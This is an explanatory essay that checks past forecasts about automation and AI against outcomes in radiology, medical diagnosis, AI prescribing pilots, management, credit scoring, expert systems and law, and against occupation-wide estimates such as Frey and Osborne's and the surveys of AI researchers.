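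Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most scans together.

Even if the forecast covered only reading images, it was wrong at five years, because no software in 2021 could read the full range of scans that radiologists read. At ten years it is much closer to being right. Knowable Magazine describes today's AI as matching or exceeding radiologists' performance, but most products answer a single question about one type of image, such as whether a chest scan shows lung nodules. Covering even part of a radiologist's day would take dozens of them. Broader systems are now arriving. Sina reports that the journal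 *Science* published a general medical-imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba in September 2026.

People usually explain the survival of radiologists by noting that reading scans is only part of the job. Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of their time, with the rest going to supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. Those other tasks keep the occupation from disappearing, but it could still shrink. If software took over all of the diagnosis and the number of scans rose by 25 per cent, as caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, hospitals would need about 17 per cent fewer radiologists.

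Payment rules protect radiologists more firmly. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Private insurers are reluctant to cover diagnosis by software alone, because one fault could harm many patients at once. Gans likens radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, and argues that people in other occupations should worry less because radiologists are doing well. But graphic designers and programmers have no such rules protecting them, so the comparison gives them little reassurance.

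### What AI does in breast screening

The best clinical evidence on AI reading of medical images comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either that system or one in which software first scored each mammogram for risk, from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

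| Result | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lång's team published the first two results in full in 2025 and the last three in January 2026. With AI, radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The cancers that appear between screenings matter most, because they include the ones that screening missed. Their rate was lower with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI-supported system was no worse on this measure, and it did.

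MASAI shows that software can safely do much of the second reader's work. It did not test Hinton's claim, since a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The reduction in reading work would be smaller in the United States, where normally only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

In other parts of radiology, the gains so far are mostly in speed. Jeff Chang, co-founder of Rad AI, says its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift by drafting the conclusions of their reports. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, warns that people can safely delegate a task to a machine only if they understand the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. Trainees who rely on the software from the start may never learn to notice them.

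### Language models and doctors on the same cases

The case conferences that INTERNIST did poorly on are now a common test for language models. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google gave 302 of them to a model and to 20 clinicians, and asked for a list of ten possible diagnoses. The model's list contained the right answer in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for clinicians working without aids. Clinicians who used the model reached 52 per cent, still less than the model alone.

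Microsoft researchers made the test more realistic in the same year. Their system and 21 experienced doctors began with a short description of the patient and had to ask questions and order tests, each at a price. The system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5 per cent of 304 cases, while the doctors averaged 20 per cent. But the doctors could not look anything up, and the journal picks cases because they are unusual, so the test is weak evidence about everyday practice.

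Peter Brodeur, Adam Rodman, Arjun Manrai and colleagues avoided both problems by using the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 model, working from the notes made when the patients arrived, gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for about two-thirds of them, compared with about half for two senior doctors. The doctors who scored the answers did not know which came from the model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are considerably stronger.

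Schwartz's forecast of a machine that could do much of a doctor's reasoning has come true for written cases, about 25 years late. Progress in clinics depends more on solving the kind of problem that stopped MYCIN. In Nairobi, the clinic company Penda Health and OpenAI tested a model that checked the notes clinicians were already typing and interrupted only when it found a likely mistake. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported recovering about equally well.

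Patients who consult a model by themselves have to supply the facts, as MYCIN's users did. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Models that received the full text named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases. People who chatted with the same models about the scenarios named one in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who did not use the models. They often left out important details. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

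### Prescriptions without a doctor's visit

Utah lets AI systems prescribe for patients under a programme that relaxes some state rules for approved experiments. In the first pilot, which began around the start of 2026, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The pilot excludes drugs with a high risk of abuse, and doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could renew prescriptions without review.

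The second pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, allows new prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the state allows Nolla Health's software to treat only acne, with a short list of drugs that patients put on the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the patient has received it. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

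The number of supervised prescriptions limits which error rates can be detected. If the true rate of serious errors were 3 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of finding none in 100 prescriptions. Finding none in the first 100 would therefore make a rate above 3 per cent unlikely, and finding none in 500 would make a rate above 0.6 per cent unlikely. Rarer errors could easily go unnoticed. That is a reasonable risk with acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but 500 checks would be too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

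## Did managers, lenders and lawyers hand their decisions to machines?

Few rules protect managers from automation the way licensing and payment rules protect doctors. A company can let a computer decide how much steel to order, or whose loan to refuse, as soon as its owners think this will be profitable. In 1960 the editors of a book about what corporations would be like in 1985 asked Herbert Simon, who had made the chess prediction three years earlier, whether machines would manage them.

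### Simon's essay on the corporation of 1985

Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" companies would be technically able to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He also predicted that relative cost would decide which functions the machines actually performed. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes both predictions and compares them with the later record.

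The cost forecast rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do the work it is relatively best at, even if one party is better at everything. Simon imagined a computer that was a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer, a clerk who takes dictation in shorthand. Although the computer was faster than both, he expected companies to employ proportionally fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers.

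Some made-up prices show why. Suppose either clerk costs $2 an hour and the computer costs $600 an hour. The computer does an hour's worth of bookkeeping for 60 cents, but an hour's worth of dictation costs $6. The company therefore uses the computer for its accounts and keeps its stenographers. In general, a machine that costs *c* an hour and works *s* times as fast as a person is cheaper when

*c* < *s* × *w*

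where *w* is the person's hourly wage. At $2 an hour, the computer takes over bookkeeping once it costs less than $2,000 an hour, and dictation once it costs less than $200.

Below $200, the stenographer's job depends on how scarce computers are. If the company has only one computer, every hour it spends on dictation is an hour it can't spend on the accounts, so the company may do better to leave dictation to a person. If the company can rent as many computers as it likes at $100 an hour, a stenographer can compete only by working for less than $1. Comparative advantage therefore predicts which tasks people will keep while machine time is short, but it doesn't guarantee them a good wage.

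Simon still expected incomes to rise. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have jobs, and he predicted an average income of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006. He was right about jobs, since American unemployment was 4.6 per cent in 2006, compared with a little under 4 per cent when he wrote. But his income forecast required growth of 3.5 per cent a year, and real output per person grew by only about 2 per cent.

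### Langlois's verdict, tested

Langlois concluded that the economic analysis in Simon's essay held up remarkably well. The essay was wrong about when the technology would arrive. Simon had written that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but Langlois observed that the 1970s are not remembered for that achievement.

Occupational data support much of the economic analysis. Simon expected people to move out of routine work and into maintenance, design, personal service and selling. "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen", he wrote. Sales workers' share of American jobs rose from 8.8 per cent in 1959 to 12.1 per cent in 1989, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Occupational Employment Trends, 1959–2007*. Bookkeepers' share fell after 1970, as it did in his example.

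But stenographers, typists and secretaries did not gain, and their combined share also began to fall after 1970. In his example, Simon assigned the dictation to either a stenographer or a computer, and left out the possibility that executives would type their own letters. Once word processors made corrections easy, many managers did so, just as engineers with CAD drew their own parts.

Simon was also right that machines were much further from replacing people's eyes, hands and legs than from replacing their reasoning. In 2026, AI systems prove theorems and write most of the code at leading laboratories, but no robot on sale can repair the pipes in an unfamiliar house.

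Langlois made his own undated forecast that it would go on making economic sense to build "idiots-savants", machines that do a narrow set of things well. Flexible machines are expensive, and it is usually cheaper to simplify the surroundings, as railway companies did when they laid track instead of building an engine that could climb over rocks. The forecast still holds for most factory robots. For office work it stopped being true within about twenty years, when companies found that they could train one general language model and sell it for thousands of different tasks.

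In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Critics tend to date the prediction to 1965, when his essays came out as *The Shape of Automation*, but it failed on either date. They also usually leave out his cost argument. In the surrounding sentences, which Muehlhauser quotes, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving machines, and in face-to-face service. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) had similarly argued that, as programming problems were solved, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics.

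### The middle manager who was due to disappear

In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published a forecast in the *Harvard Business Review* called "Management in the 1980's". Michael (1962) quotes its main points in *Cybernation*. Industrial engineers had taken planning away from factory workers, and Leavitt and Whisler expected new specialists with computers to take it away from middle managers. They also expected large companies to centralise and fewer people to do more work. Some middle managers would rise into the top group, while others would find their work more routine, with lower status and pay.

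Donald Michael, a social scientist, wrote *Cybernation* for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Californian think tank. He coined the title word to cover both automation and computers. He predicted that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would think as well as "most middle-level people" whose jobs required them to think. He also questioned where displaced managers could go, since other firms would soon have computers too, there were few top management jobs, and not everyone could sell.

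Michael's evidence included the Census Bureau, which needed 50 statisticians in 1960 for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. But tabulating is a well-structured task, and he drew conclusions from it about work that mostly is not well structured.

Leavitt checked his own forecast in the mid-1960s. *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, which he wrote with Klahr, reported that middle line managers "have not been swept away". Computers had replaced many routine jobs lower down, and information was becoming more centralised, but it was not clear that decision-making was too. Klahr and Leavitt pointed out that 1986 was still twenty years away, and they expected programs that solve problems by rules of thumb to bring a new spurt of progress.

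The predicted loss of a whole layer of management did not happen by the predicted date. Managers made up 9.4 per cent of American workers in 1959, 10.0 per cent in 1979, 12.0 per cent in 1989 and 14.6 per cent in 2007, according to the Economic Policy Institute. These figures cover managers at every level, and some of the growth may reflect more generous job titles, but they are still hard to reconcile with the loss of a whole layer.

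Studies of individual organisations differed on whether the number of middle managers fell after computers arrived. Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, found four that measured a fall and four that pointed to a rise. Interviews in 19 insurance companies showed fewer levels of management, but at a shoe manufacturer, new systems cut clerical staff by 17 per cent and increased managerial staff by more than 22 per cent.

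Pinsonneault and Kraemer proposed that whether computers reduced middle management depended on who controlled the computing. Where top managers made the decisions, including those about computing, they used computers to cut middle management. Where middle managers controlled the computing, they used the extra information to justify more analysis and more staff. This is plausible, but only one of the studies that found a fall had defined "middle management", so the studies that disagreed may not have counted the same people. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 article, still called the research inconsistent after thirty years.

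In 1988 the management writer Peter Drucker repeated the forecast with a new date, predicting that in twenty years the typical large business would have no more than a third as many managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite this as a cut of over 60 per cent within a decade, half the time Drucker gave.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler, 1958: fewer middle managers, most of them with more routine jobs | 1980s | Managers' share of US jobs grew by a fifth between 1979 and 1989 | Wrong direction on numbers |
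| Simon, 1960: machines match the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | Arguable from the mid-2020s | Timing, by a factor of about six |
| Simon, 1960: machines technically able to do every job in an organisation | Before 1985 | Not yet, because of physical work | Timing, over 40 years |
| Michael, 1962: machines think as well as most middle-level staff | 1982 | Arguable from about 2022 | Timing, by a factor of three |
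| *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, 1968: business judgment stays human | 1975, "or ever" | Right for 1975 | None so far |
| Drucker, 1988: large businesses have a third as many managers | 2008 | Managers' share of US jobs grew | Wrong direction |

In October 2024 the research firm Gartner forecast that, through 2026, a fifth of organisations would use AI to remove more than half of their middle-management positions. Official statistics do not separate middle managers from other managers, so this forecast will be as hard to check as the 1958 one.

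### When a formula beats an expert

Managers kept making their own decisions despite evidence that machines could make some kinds of judgment better than people could. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing statistical prediction, in which a formula weighs the facts, with clinical prediction, in which an expert does. He reviewed about twenty studies, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formula did at least as well as the expert in practically all of them.

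One of the studies, by Theodore Sarbin in 1943, compared university counsellors with a formula at forecasting new students' grades. The counsellors interviewed each student and had a file of test results. The formula used only two facts from the file, the student's rank at school and one aptitude test score. Among men, the formula's forecasts had a correlation of 0.45 with later grades (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.35 for the counsellors. Among women, the results were almost equal, at 0.70 for the formula and 0.69 for the counsellors.

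Inconsistency explains part of the gap. An expert who sees the same file twice may give two different answers, and a formula can't. Suppose a counsellor weighs the evidence exactly as well as the formula on average, but with random slips. The correlation between the counsellor's forecasts and the outcomes is then

*r*(counsellor) = *r*(formula) × √*R*

where *R* is the correlation between the forecasts the counsellor makes for the same files on two occasions. If *R* is 0.6, a correlation of 0.45 drops to 0.35, the size of the gap Sarbin found among men. In 1974 Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed how much consistency matters. Formulas did well even with randomly chosen weights, provided that each fact counted in the right direction.

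Grove and Meehl's 1996 paper *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas almost always equalled or outperformed human judgment. In 2000, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, statistically combined the studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

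| Result | Studies, out of 136 |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 63 |
| About equal | 65 |
| Expert clearly more accurate | 8 |

Other ways of analysing the data lowered the formula's share of clear wins from nearly half to a third. Experts' training and experience made no measurable difference. Experts did worse, relative to the formulas, when they had interviewed the person. The only consistent feature of the eight exceptions was that the experts had more information than the formula. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies in mental health, also found formulas more accurate, but only somewhat.

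An expert can also know something decisive that the formula omits. Meehl's example was a formula that correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema on Friday nights. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But experts think they have found such exceptions far more often than they actually have.

Meehl was therefore right about what formulas could do, and his claim was already true when he published it, but few professions changed their practice as a result. Practitioners objected that formulas are dehumanising, that each patient is an individual, and that their own expertise must count for something. There were also practical obstacles, since in most clinics the formula would replace the judgment of the person who had to adopt it. A psychologist who is right 66 times in 100 instead of 60 will also hardly notice the difference,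 and often never learns what happened to the patient.

### Why lenders were different

Lending was the main exception. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in California to sell formulas to lenders. By the company's account, they wrote to fifty lenders and received one reply. The company's FICO score now influences most consumer lending in the United States.

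To build a score, a statistician takes thousands of old loans and finds which facts in the borrowers' records correlated with repayment. Each fact adds or subtracts points. A long record without a missed payment raises the score, and several recent loan applications lower it. Designers often set the scale so that every 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. If 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults at a score of 600, then 60 do at 620.

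| Score | Borrowers who repay for each who defaults | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 | 0.8% |

The formula ranks the applicants, and people at the lender then decide how much risk to accept by choosing a cut-off score. If the lender earns $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on one that is not, it needs more than 50 good borrowers for each bad one to make a profit, which corresponds to a score of about 615.

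Lenders had more reason than psychologists to adopt scores. A loan is either repaid or not, usually within a few years, and the lender records the result. The lender also bears the loss, so slightly better forecasts across a million loans increase its profit. Scores were even more useful for credit cards, because no bank could afford to have an officer interview every applicant for a $500 limit.

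The law also helped credit scoring spread. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress soon added race, age and other grounds. The regulations that followed explicitly recognised statistically sound scoring systems. A lender accused of bias could show a court how its formula worked more easily than it could explain a loan officer's impression of an applicant.

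Credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment histories, had meanwhile moved their files onto computers. Simon had described this strategy in 1960 as stabilising the surroundings so that a simple machine can work in them. A general-purpose FICO score appeared in 1989. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, urged lenders to use it and introduced software that assessed whole applications.

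Susan Wharton Gates, Vanessa Perry and Peter Zorn reported in 2002 that Freddie Mac's software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, the staff who approve or refuse loans. The software also approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had served poorly. They worked with Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with what Grove and colleagues found elsewhere.

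The job of loan officer survived, but the work changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just over 200,000 loan officers in the mid-1990s, 373,000 at the height of the housing boom in 2006 and about 300,000 in 2024. A mortgage officer now mainly finds customers, explains the options and collects documents, often for commission, while software makes most of the approval decision. The number of clerks who check and authorise credit has fallen from about 86,000 in 2000 to less than half that now.

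Large loans to businesses still depend much more on human judgment. These borrowers are few and differ greatly, so there are too few similar past cases to build a reliable formula. A lender may also want to judge the people running the business or negotiate terms that reduce the risk.

### XCON and the upkeep of rules

Expert systems gave companies another way to automate decisions in the 1980s. They applied specialists' rules instead of weights calculated from past cases. The best known in business was XCON, also called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment. Customers ordered a computer as a long list of cabinets, circuit boards and cables. XCON checked that the parts worked together, added what was missing and drew a plan of where each part went.

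By 1986 XCON was saving Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use, which saved about $10 million a year in total, or $100,000 each on average. XCON, the most famous success, saved about 400 times as much as the average DuPont system, so anyone who judged expert systems by it would have expected far too much from the others.

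XCON also took a lot of work to maintain. It began with fewer than a thousand rules and had about 6,200 by 1987, when its maintainers reported that roughly half of them changed every year, which is about twelve per working day. New products needed new rules, and each new rule could conflict with old ones, as Schwartz and colleagues had found in medical programs. A credit score is much easier to update, because a statistician can recalculate all its weights from recent loans.

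Sceptics judged the market well. In a 1984 article that Muehlhauser quotes, *Fortune* predicted that expert systems would improve on human experts only in uses that were "very specialized and very few". Product configuration and credit approval both fit that description.

### Lawyers

Michael also expected computers to search and evaluate legal material automatically, which would change how lawyers spent their time. He thought that once computers could do much of professionals' routine work, the need for additional professionals "may be only moderate".

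Lexis, a legal database that went on sale in 1973, soon let lawyers search the full text of court decisions from a terminal. But the number of lawyers and judges in the United States rose from 272,000 in 1970 to 927,000 in 2000, and their share of all workers doubled. Legislatures passed more laws, business became more complicated and people sued more often. Restrictions on entry to the profession also weakened, so part of the growth came from demand that earlier limits had held back.

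Richard Susskind, a British adviser on legal technology, made the most detailed later forecasts. In *The Future of Law* (1996) he predicted that, within about twenty years, lawyers and clients would communicate mainly by e-mail. Many lawyers thought this absurd because they considered e-mail insecure. The prediction came true well within that period.

Susskind's larger prediction in the same book was that legal service would turn from individual advice into information that many people could use at once. By 2016 people could buy standard wills and company documents online, but most legal work was still advice to individual clients. He was right about the technology but made a scope error by applying the prediction to too much legal work. In *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013) he predicted that legal institutions would change more in two decades than in the previous two centuries. That prediction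 runs to 2033 and has no criterion for judging whether it came true.

Language models have since made Susskind's idea of legal information much more practical. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the American bar exam in March 2023, and current models can draft a contract or summarise a case file in minutes. The American Bar Association found that 30 per cent of lawyers' offices used AI in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, and the share is certainly higher now.

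Employment of lawyers and paralegals has not yet fallen. The American Bar Association counted about 950,000 licensed lawyers in 1996 and about 1.3 million in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were about 865,000 lawyer jobs in 2024 and expected 4 per cent growth by 2034. The number of paralegals, who do much of the searching and drafting that software has sped up, roughly doubled between 2000 and 2024.

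Licensing explains part of this. In most American states only a lawyer may give legal advice for payment, and lawyers must answer for anything they file in court. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have since dealt with hundreds of similar filings.

Demand for legal help could also grow a good deal. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little help, or none, with 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. If AI makes lawyers cheaper, some of these people will hire one. But many will ask a chatbot instead, and lawyers will not get that extra work, just as illustrators do not get the work that goes to image generators.

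### Judges

In 1977 the law professor Anthony D'Amato published "Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?" He took seriously the idea that computers could decide questions of law while people still established the facts. He gave no date, so the idea can't be judged on timing, but almost fifty years later judges still decide cases in every major legal system.

Judges have been slow to follow formulas, even as advice. A 2011 Kentucky law required them to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant awaiting trial. The economist Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, then fell back as judges returned to their earlier habits. The judges could overrule the score, unlike a clerk at a bank with a set cut-off.

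Private arbitration, in which the parties choose someone to settle their dispute outside court, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The software analyses the claims and drafts a decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and signs the award.

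## How accurate have surveys and occupation-wide estimates been since 2013?

In 2013 two researchers at Oxford University estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Other researchers have since polled thousands of AI specialists about when machines will do particular tasks, and one institute ran a forecasting tournament. These sources recorded both cautious and bold forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. On intellectual work, machines mostly gained abilities sooner than the specialists expected. People who read the occupation ratings as predictions of job losses expected the losses much too soon.

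### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne began with 70 occupations that they felt confident about. With a group of colleagues, they read each one's description in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They labelled an occupation 1 if they judged that the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise.

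They expected three kinds of work to be hard to automate: handling objects in awkward places, creative work, and dealing with people. They chose nine O*NET scores that rate occupations on such abilities, including finger dexterity, originality, knowledge of fine arts, and negotiation. A program called a classifier then learned from the 70 examples how these scores related to the labels.

The classifier gave each of the 702 occupations a number *f* and turned it into a probability:

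*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*f*)

A value of 0 means a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.85 means 70 per cent. The classifier calculated each occupation's probability mainly from the labelled occupations with similar scores. An occupation unlike any labelled one would get about 50 per cent.

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs in 2010 were in occupations with more than a 70 per cent probability of automation, and 33 per cent were in occupations with less than a 30 per cent probability. The first figure depends slightly on the cut-off, since maids and housekeeping cleaners, who held about one job in a hundred, were rated at 69 per cent.

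| Occupation | Probability that computers could take it over |
|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% |
| Architects | 1.8% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 4.2% |
| Software developers (applications) | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | 4.7% |
| Graphic designers | 8.2% |
| Desktop publishers | 16% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Architectural and civil drafters | 52% |
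| Technical writers | 89% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% |
| Paralegals | 94% |

Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent is the share of jobs they considered "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance, and the other work people might do once a machine had freed some of their time.

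Readers mostly ignored these limits. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, summarised the result as an estimate that algorithms would automate half of American employment within 20 years. Architect Magazine's *Why Architects Can't Be Automated* reassured its readers with architects' score of 1.8 per cent, which it treated as their risk of automation over the next 20 years.

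### How much depends on the labels and the model

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, tested Frey and Osborne's labels for 70 occupations by asking other people to label the same occupations. Frey and Osborne had labelled 37 of the 70 as automatable, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017).

| Who labelled the 70 occupations | Average number at risk |
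|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's group | 37 |
| 473 readers of a news website | 36.5 |
| 200 AI researchers | 31.1 |
| 101 robotics researchers | 29.0 |

If the final figure moved in proportion to the labels, the AI researchers' answers would have lowered it from 47 per cent to about 40, and the robotics researchers' answers to about 37, which are still large shares. *More than programming* (Walsh, 2023) objects that many of the occupations belonged somewhere between 0 and 1. Software will probably take over parts of accounting, for example, but not all of it.

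Frey and Osborne tested their classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89 per cent of the time. This shows only that the nine scores could be used to reproduce the group's opinions. Nobody could check the opinions themselves, because they were about the future.

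The classifier's estimates also contradicted some of the labels. The American Action Forum, a think tank, pointed out in *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* that the group had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet the model gave them a 94 per cent probability of automation. It gave surveyors, whom the group had labelled automatable, only 38 per cent. Nine of the 70 labelled occupations were either labelled automatable but scored below 70 per cent, or labelled not automatable but scored above it. Frey and Osborne regarded this as an advantage because the model could correct mistaken labels, but they had no data on outcomes to show whether the label or the model was wrong.

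The largest disagreement came from a 2016 study that used a different method. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used a survey of what individual workers do and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, and that most do some tasks that are hard to automate.

Stephany and Lorenz thought the type of model explained more of the gap than the data on tasks did. They asked 35 Austrian experts about the country's 100 most common occupations and fitted several models to the answers. Models that required a yes or no for each occupation put far more jobs at high risk than models that accepted a share. If 65 of 100 experts expect machines to take over an occupation's typical tasks, the first kind of model may record a yes, which pushes estimates for similar occupations towards 100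 per cent. The second kind records 0.65, which keeps those estimates near 65 per cent, below the usual threshold for high risk.

### What happened to employment

Michael Handel tested the popular reading in a 2022 study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics by following employment in 27 occupations that well-known writings on automation had used as examples. Their combined employment grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than employment in all occupations (6.6 per cent) and close to the Bureau's projection (7.8 per cent).

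The table sets some of Handel's figures beside Frey and Osborne's ratings.

| Occupation | Rating | Jobs in 2008 | Jobs in 2018 | Change | Bureau's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 341,600 | 167,700 | −51% | −11% |
| Loan officers | 98% | 327,800 | 316,200 | −4% | +10% |
| Paralegals | 94% | 301,500 | 342,900 | +14% | +26% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | 426,700 | 250,300 | −41% | −3% |
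| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 50,900 | 76,100 | +49% | +22% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 759,200 | 823,900 | +9% | +13% |

The two steep falls, in telemarketing and programming jobs, had little to do with AI. The Bureau's analysts attributed the first mostly to do-not-call lists and caller ID, and expected most of the further decline in programming jobs to come from work moving abroad. The Bureau's projections were much less accurate for single occupations than for the group, where its errors cancelled out.

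Handel described Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by that much in 20 years, which they had explicitly declined to make. His list of occupations also included lawyers and surgeons, whom they had rated safe. So although his study is a good test of what the public believed, it is a poor test of their ratings. It also ends before offices began using language models.

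Later employment figures do not support the popular reading of Frey and Osborne, that 47 per cent of American jobs would disappear by 2033. They started from about 143 million jobs in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32* (2023) implies about 164 million in 2022 and projects 169 million for 2032. For employment to fall 47 per cent below its 2010 level by 2033, more than half of all American jobs would now have to disappear in about seven years. The number of accountants and auditors, an occupation they gave a 94 per cent probability of automation, rose from about 1.2 million in 2010 to about 1.6 million in 2024.

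Desktop publishers lost most of their work to designers and office staff, despite a low automation rating of 16 per cent. The method could not have predicted this, because it did not consider who else might do a task once software made it easy.

### The creative occupations rated as safe

Language and image models first affected several of the occupations with the lowest ratings, while roofers, rated at 90 per cent, still work by hand. Illustrators (4.2 per cent) and graphic designers (8.2 per cent) began losing commissions to image generators in 2022. Freelance writers (3.8 per cent) have also lost commissions to chatbots, and coding agents now write much of the code that software developers (4.2 per cent) used to write themselves.

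These ratings estimated the chance that machines could do a whole occupation, and no machine can yet do everything an illustrator or a developer does. A low rating can therefore be accurate even if a tool does half the work. But anyone who used the list to predict which occupations AI would affect first, as the architecture press did, got the order badly wrong.

Frey and Osborne argued that computers could easily produce something new, but that it was hard to state people's creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. They concluded that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated in the following decades. They mistakenly assumed that these values had to be written into a program, whereas image generators learned from existing pictures.

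In the same paper, they wrote that computers could already automate almost any task outside the three bottlenecks, given enough data to recognise patterns. They also predicted that programs would learn to write code from large collections of it and eventually outdo human programmers. The classifier couldn't take this into account because its only inputs were the nine scores, and software development scores well on originality.

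They were more accurate about robots. They expected the main problems of seeing and handling objects to remain largely unsolved for a decade or two, and thirteen years later most are still unsolved.

### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in California, led large surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents.

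The 2023 survey asked when 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each respondent matched three years with three probabilities for each of four tasks. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast year is when the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent.

The 2016 dates below come from an earlier paper by Grace and others, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*

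| Survey | Task | Forecast year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Fold laundry as well as a clothes-shop worker | 2022 | No robot could by then |
| 2016 | Write short programs, such as one that sorts a list | 2024 | 2021 |
| 2016 | Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 |
| 2016 | Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |
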